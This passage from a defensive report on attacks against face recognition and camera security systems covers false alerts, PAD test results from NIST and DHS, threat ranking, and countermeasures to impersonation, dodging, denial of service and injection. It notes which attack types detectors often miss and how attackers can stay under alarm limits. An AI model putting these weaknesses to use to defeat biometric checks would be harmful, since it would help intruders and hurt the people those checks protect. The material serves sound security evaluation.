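False alerts are easier to count, but the count does not measure the harm. According to the Metropolitan Police's annual figures, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely matched and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Shaun Thompson had a worse experience. According to the South East Londoner, a local news site, officers held him for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. He has brought a legal challenge. No attacker caused these false matches, but a deliberate one would expose its target to the same treatment.

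Eight of the ten people in the annual figures were black. The force, quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, calls the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on the share of passers-by who were black. Assuming everyone had the same risk, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5% of the time if half the passers-by were black, and about 0.3% of the time if a third were. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, so neither calculation proves that the algorithm is biased, but ten cases are too few to show that it is not.

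### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a system that searches school camera footage for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The software had mistaken an empty crisp packet for a possible firearm. A 16-year-old student had the packet with him outside after football practice. BBC News reported that armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

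According to the police account given to the BBC, human reviewers had already checked the alert and found no threat, but the principal missed their message and passed the alert on. The supplier, Omnilert, expressed regret and said that the process had worked as intended, with rapid human verification. That is true of the review, but the student was handcuffed because the principal had not seen its result.

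In this report's terms, this was an accidental fabrication, because the software reported an object that was not there. The same mistake at a face-operated door might have let in a stranger or made someone look at the camera again. At a weapon detector, it brought armed officers to a teenager, and a nervous movement could have got him killed. The student told reporters that he no longer felt safe waiting outside.

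Rare errors add up across many cameras. If a school district has 1,000 cameras and each raises one false gun alert every two years, reviewers get 500 a year, or nearly three per school day. If they wrongly pass on or fail to cancel 1% of these, police respond to five harmless objects a year, possibly with no real gun in that year. Staff who have seen this happen may hesitate when an alert is real. An attacker could trigger false alerts on purpose, either to provoke an armed response or to teach the school to ignore its alarms.

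### Ranking the threats at one site

For each threat, the site's owner can multiply the expected number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss if it does, then compare the results. The numbers will be rough, but to estimate them the owner has to consider what the site would lose.

Suppose a hospital uses face recognition to open a medicine cabinet. It expects two attempts a year to impersonate a nurse, each with a 5% chance of success and a loss of £20,000 if it succeeds, so the expected loss is £2,000 a year. It also expects two deliberate outages a year, each with a 2% chance of delaying an urgent dose and causing harm that the hospital values at £500,000. The expected loss from outages is £20,000 a year, ten times as much. In this case the hospital should worry more about being unable to open the cabinet than about impersonation, even though impersonation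 seems the more obvious threat.

Without such figures, the following order is a reasonable starting point.

| Site | First | Second | Third | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Impersonation | Denial of service | Dodging | Urgent access, as at the medicine cabinet |
| Phone or bank login | Impersonation | Denial of service | Dodging | A weak passcode or call centre |
| Border gate | Impersonation | Denial of service | Dodging | A search of live faces for wanted people |
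| Watchlist camera | Dodging | Denial of service | Impersonation | Guards who act on an alert without checking it |
| Weapon detector | Dodging | Denial of service | False detection | Armed responders and very few real weapons |

An attack's chance of success depends partly on whether staff are present. Ngan and colleagues link the concern about presentation attacks to remote enrolment and login, where no trained attendant watches the camera and an attacker can present anything to it. A guard beside a door would notice a screen or a crude mask, which makes impersonation harder. A guard at a watchlist camera helps less against dodging, because he gets no alert to prompt him to look. Staff also discover a denial of service sooner, provided the failure is visible.

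At a door that uses 1:N matching, a large gallery makes impersonation a greater concern unless the owner has raised the threshold to match. With a long watchlist, raising the threshold makes dodging a greater concern, while leaving it unchanged means that guards have to stop more innocent people and may lose patience.

The fallback check used when a door's camera fails can change how the threats rank. If that check is as strict as the camera, denial of service causes delays. If it is a guard who accepts any plausible badge, anyone who can stop the camera can also get in, so the owner should rank denial of service with impersonation.

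## How each threat is tested and countered

To rank the threats at a site, its owner needs to know how often each attack would succeed there. Published tests provide only part of this information. Most examine only presentation attack detection (PAD), but the camera, the quality check and the comparison also affect whether an attack works.

### The standard error rates

The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD) defines two main error rates for the PAD software alone and separate rates for impostors and concealers who attack a complete system.

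| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks that the PAD software takes for genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the PAD software takes for attacks |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of impostor attacks that a complete 1:1 system accepts |
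| Impostor attack presentation identification rate (IAPIR) | Share of impostor attacks for which a complete 1:N system returns the target or, if that is enough for the attacker, anyone |
| Concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR) | Share of concealer attacks that a complete 1:1 system rejects |
| Concealer attack presentation non-identification rate (CAPNIR) | Share of concealer attacks for which a complete 1:N system does not return the concealer's own entry or, if the attacker needs that, returns nobody |

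The two versions of CAPNIR correspond to the weaker and stronger conditions for dodging.

Testers calculate attack rates separately for each type of artefact, such as silicone masks, because an average can hide a complete failure. In an ISO/IEC example with ten types, one system detects 90% of attacks overall because it always stops nine types and never stops the tenth. Another detects 85% of attacks of every type. An attacker who learns about the tenth type will defeat the first system every time, so that system is the better choice only if something else at the site rules that type out.

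The standard defines no success rate for denial of service. Testers can still measure how often a system fails to respond and how long it takes to process a presentation, both with and without an attack. BPCER is also relevant, because a genuine user whom the software flags as an attacker may be refused service.

### Why a PAD score is not the rate of successful attacks

Suppose an intruder presents 100 masks at a door. The PAD software classifies 10 as genuine, and the matcher would accept 30 of the 100 as the employee. If the two results are independent, about 3 masks open the door. If the 10 masks that fool the PAD software are also the best likenesses, all 10 may open it. If they are the worst likenesses, none will. The APCER, the share of masks that pass the PAD software, is 10% in every case, but the IAPAR, the share that pass both checks, can be anything from 0% to 10%.

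Better PAD can help a dodger if the system discards flagged images before searching the watchlist. Suppose 100 disguised people on a watchlist pass a camera, and the search would identify 25 of them. The PAD software flags 80 of the 100, including 20 of those 25. If the system discards the flagged images, it identifies only 5 people, and the CAPNIR rises from 75% to 95%. The owner of a watchlist camera should therefore search flagged images anyway and send the PAD alarm to a guard. At a door, rejecting a flagged image is the right response.

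### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 presentation attack detection (PAD) algorithms, submitted by 45 developers in January and February 2023. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, meaning attempts not to look like oneself. The test used about 20,000 attack presentations of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST named only the attack types that several developers' algorithms could detect well, so that developers would not tune their software to the others.

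The table gives the best result for each type on still images. The middle columns show the attacks missed when the software flagged 1% of genuine users, and the last two show the genuine users flagged when it missed 1% of attacks.

| Attack type | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion | Flagged, impersonation | Flagged, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| Photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
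| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% | 6.9% | 15.1% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | Not tested | 12% | Not tested | 3.5% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | Not tested | 0% | Not tested | 0.05% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
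| Undisclosed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% | Not tested | 2.8% |

No buyer could have obtained all the figures in one column, because different algorithms achieved them. The algorithm that missed no silicone masks, from the Saudi company STCON, missed at least 42% of type 7 attacks. Typical results were also far worse than the best ones, with more than half of the 82 algorithms missing about 90% or more of type 1 attacks. The 0% for silicone masks comes from 207 images, so even if these were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

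Evasion looks much harder to detect than impersonation, partly because fewer algorithms competed to detect it, but the gap also appears within a single algorithm. An entry from the Taiwanese company CyberLink missed 1% of silicone masks when checking for impersonation and 60% of the same images when checking for evasion. For type 4, it missed 13% and 63%. The gap for silicone masks depended heavily on the setting, because the evasion function would also have missed only 1% if it had been set to flag 4.1% of genuine users instead of 1%.

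Ngan and colleagues also added up the scores of four strong algorithms. For impersonation, this reduced the share of type 1 attacks missed from 7% to 0.4%, and for evasion it reduced the share of type 4 attacks missed from 62% to 26%. But the combination did worse than the best single algorithm on evasion attacks that used a photo or screen whose edges were out of view, missing 15% compared with 6%. It is also slow, as the four impersonation algorithms would take about 11 seconds per image if they ran one after another on NIST's server.

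Some algorithms missed fewer attacks in videos than in stills, while others missed more. In the evasion test, an algorithm from Kakao Brain missed 11% of attacks in stills and 4% in videos of the same events, while one from Aware missed 68% in stills and 81% in videos.

The results apply to software that judges a stored colour image. NIST did not test depth or infrared sensors, systems that ask the user to turn their head, or injection attacks. The people in the pictures looked at a fixed camera with a neutral expression, so the false alarm rate in a crowd could be quite different. Ngan and colleagues used only attacks that developers could read about, and the attackers did not adapt to the software, so the test does not show how the algorithms would perform against someone who had studied them.

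The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later tested selfie checks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems, which require nothing of the user, stayed within the limit for missed attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something, stayed within the limit for missed attacks. ISO/IEC warns that PAD error rates depend on the artefacts and the tester's skill, and that another laboratory may not reproduce them, so the DHS and NIST figures cannot show whether PAD has improved since 2023.

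### The threshold conflict

Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder, but it also makes dodging easier and rejects more genuine users. Suppose that scores average 0.70 for genuine users, 0.45 for skilled impersonators compared with their targets, and 0.50 for disguised people compared with their own entries. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 and there is no presentation attack detection (PAD), the results are as follows.

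| Threshold | Impersonators accepted | Dodgers missed | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 69% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.60 | 7% | 84% | 16% |

The 2023 edition of the standard added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which is the sum of the IAPAR and the rate at which the system refuses genuine users. In the example, it is 69% at a threshold of 0.40, 33% at 0.50 and 23% at 0.60. Reporting RIAPAR stops a developer from advertising resistance to impostors that comes from refusing nearly everybody. But it gives both errors equal weight, although the operators of a bank vault and a gym would weigh them very differently. It also does not measure dodging.

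An owner may also need a higher threshold than the average false match rate suggests. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system in the rally's matching test falsely matched demographically similar pairs about 11 times as often as random ones. At a threshold meant to give 1 false match in 100,000, an intruder who impersonates someone demographically similar would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being accepted. To bring that chance back to 1 in 100,000, the owner has to raise the threshold, which also rejects more genuine users.

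PAD has its own threshold, with the same conflict between catching attackers and letting honest people through. At a border with 10,000 travellers a day, a BPCER of 1% sends 100 honest people to an officer. Catching 99% of type 4 attacks with the best algorithm in NIST's impersonation test would send 2,000. If one traveller a day is an attacker, practically all the alarms are false in either case, but officers can probably handle 100 of them. In the DHS rally, one active system missed no attacks but failed the test because it flagged too many genuine users, apparently 6% against a limit of 5%.

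Two algorithms from Yoti returned no result for about 39% of NIST's genuine images, either by design or because of an error. NIST treated every missing result as a detected attack, which raised the algorithms' BPCER, the share of genuine images wrongly classified as attacks. At a real gate, the same failures would deny service to genuine travellers even if nobody had attacked the system.

### Remedies against impersonation

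A second factor, such as a card or a code, is the most dependable remedy. An intruder using the 30 master faces that Paik and colleagues made for Amazon's service would match at least one of 300 employees about 29% of the time at a door that compares him with all of them. If he first has to present an employee's card, the system compares him only with that employee, and his chance falls to about 1 in 900. He also has to obtain the card, and knowing about the rule doesn't help him get it. The drawback is that people lose cards, lend them and leave them at home. A second factor also gives little protection against coercion, because an attacker who can force an employee to look into the camera can probably take the card too.

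Supervised capture means someone watches the person in front of the camera. A guard should notice a phone held up to the lens and may notice a silicone mask, but cannot see an injected video. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees. Some owners will therefore post a guard only at busy times, and an attacker who knows the schedule will come at another time.

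Presentation attack detection (PAD) is cheaper than a guard and can run all night, but active PAD takes time. Idemia Public Security's active system averaged 23 seconds per transaction in the DHS rally, so 300 employees would need nearly two hours to pass through a single door. Paravision's passive software took 2.3 seconds, but that figure covers only the computation.

A bank cannot supervise in person every customer who uses a phone for a face check. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, suggests low limits on new accounts and another check before the first large withdrawal. He works for a vendor and gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. These limits do not stop impersonation, but they reduce what an attacker can take before somebody notices. They also inconvenience honest new customers.

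### Remedies against dodging

Several cameras make dodging harder, especially if their positions and lighting differ. The costs are the equipment and the extra false alerts described earlier.

The choice of recognition model also matters. In Borsukiewicz and colleagues' face paint experiment, TransFace withstood even attackers who knew the model, at least when they used this kind of paint on volunteers. The winning entry in the 2025 competition had an easier test, because the organisers calculated their attacks on a different model.

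Other sensors can detect some attacks that a colour camera misses. A depth sensor shows that a photograph is flat, and near-infrared light may make face paint look different from the pattern its designer calculated. Neither helps much against a dodger wearing ordinary sunglasses and a scarf. Matching an infrared image to a police photograph taken in normal light can also reduce accuracy, so a second sensor may work better as an alarm than as a replacement for the colour camera.

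A person can notice a covered face or someone who turns away from every camera. At a staffed entrance, the guard can ask visitors to lower their scarves, which takes a few seconds each and defeats the simplest form of dodging even if everybody knows the rule. On a street, police would have to stop people who cover their faces because they are cold or ill. NIST's evasion test has the same problem because it counts surgical masks as attacks. The best algorithms found all of them, but a street camera that raised an alarm for each mask would raise too many false alarms in winter to be useful.

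Owners can test how well these measures work by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having some of them walk past in disguise. They may soon have a standard method for such trials. The current standard for testing biometric systems in operation dates from 2012, and according to Biometric Update's *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing*, a new draft adds presentation attack detection (PAD), morphs and deepfakes.

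### Remedies against denial of service

A cap on the number of boxes or the processing time prevents endless delay but can lose real detections. The cap is more useful if reaching it also triggers an alarm. In the Overload experiment, an alarm at 200 boxes would easily have separated the attacked images from the clean ones.

An attacker who knows the box limit can stay at 199 boxes, but duplicate removal then needs at most about 20,000 comparisons, instead of up to 288 million for 24,000 boxes. That removes nearly all the delay at this stage. The attacker could still slow down the later recognition stage, because 199 phantom faces at 5 milliseconds each would add about a second per frame. The owner therefore needs a limit at every stage whose work grows with the number of boxes.

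Developers can also train a detector on images from latency attacks so that it learns to give empty background a low score. This takes extra computing time and may make the detector miss small or distant people, who are easy to confuse with background. The retrained detector can also remain vulnerable to attacks that were not in its training images. A fair test must therefore let the attacker calculate a new pattern against the retrained detector, and measure missed people as well as speed.

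Camera health checks compare the current picture with a stored view of the same scene and look for blur, a strange colour, a frozen clock or a moved camera. These checks should easily detect the plain coloured films in Zolfi and colleagues' experiment, but the faint calculated spots would be harder to detect. Dirt, rain and a new poster on the wall will cause false alarms. Having a staff member walk past each camera once a day is a better test of person detection because it covers everything from the lens to the alert. It would not reveal a pattern that hides only other kinds of object.

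An alarm for implausibly empty scenes works best in busy places. At the station entrance in the earlier example, someone passes every ten seconds on average. An alarm triggered by any two-minute gap between detections would give about 19 false alarms a year there, if people arrived independently and at the same rate day and night. In the storeroom corridor, with one person an hour, a gap would have to last 12 hours to be equally suspicious. A real site needs different limits for nights and holidays. Comparing the camera's count with another is often quicker: if a turnstile has moved 40 times and the camera has detected nobody, something is wrong. An attacker who knows about these alarms can avoid them by hiding only himself, so the owner still needs the remedies against dodging.

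### Injection attacks

PAD examines what is in front of the camera, so an attacker who replaces the camera's output can often bypass it. Deepfake detection can also miss this attack, because the injected video may be genuine. In Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, Filip Stiglic of the vendor Innovatrics gives the example of attackers filming people without their knowledge.

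ISO/IEC's proposed international standard, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), separates the way an attacker gets false data into the system from the data itself. Defences against the injection include detecting virtual cameras and securing the channel between the camera and the software. Defences against the false data include asking for a response the attacker could not have recorded in advance and looking for traces of manipulation. A system needs both kinds, since an attacker may find a new way in and a perfect forgery has no traces.

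The owner of a fixed door camera has more control over it than a bank has over a customer's phone. The door camera can sign its images, and the owner can lock away the cables and the server, but the bank has to rely on a device that the attacker may own. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts consider signatures from the camera's firmware possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. They also warn that an attacker can repeat a successful injection many times, whereas somebody has to carry out each presentation attack by hand.

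Innovatrics compares the movements that a phone's sensors record with changes in the picture. According to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*, ethical hackers failed to inject video into its system during a 16-day test. The hackers had no access to the source code or internal documents, so the result does not show how well the system would resist an attacker who knows the defence in detail. The account also comes from the companies involved.

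Europe already has a method for testing injection attack detection, CEN/TS 18099, which CEN published as *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). National bodies voted in late 2024 on a proposal for an international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, and a working group circulated the first working draft in April 2025. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the standard as a working draft whose comment period had closed. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories expects the standard to need almost two more years to mature.

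Until then, a buyer can ask for a test against the European method, but should check which devices and attacks the laboratory covered. A good PAD certificate is no substitute for this test. The terminology is also unsettled. Biometric Update's *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks* quotes a proposal's complaint that there is "no shared way of talking about injection attacks".

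Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes withstanding inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk biometric systems, which include remote identification but not simple 1:1 verification.
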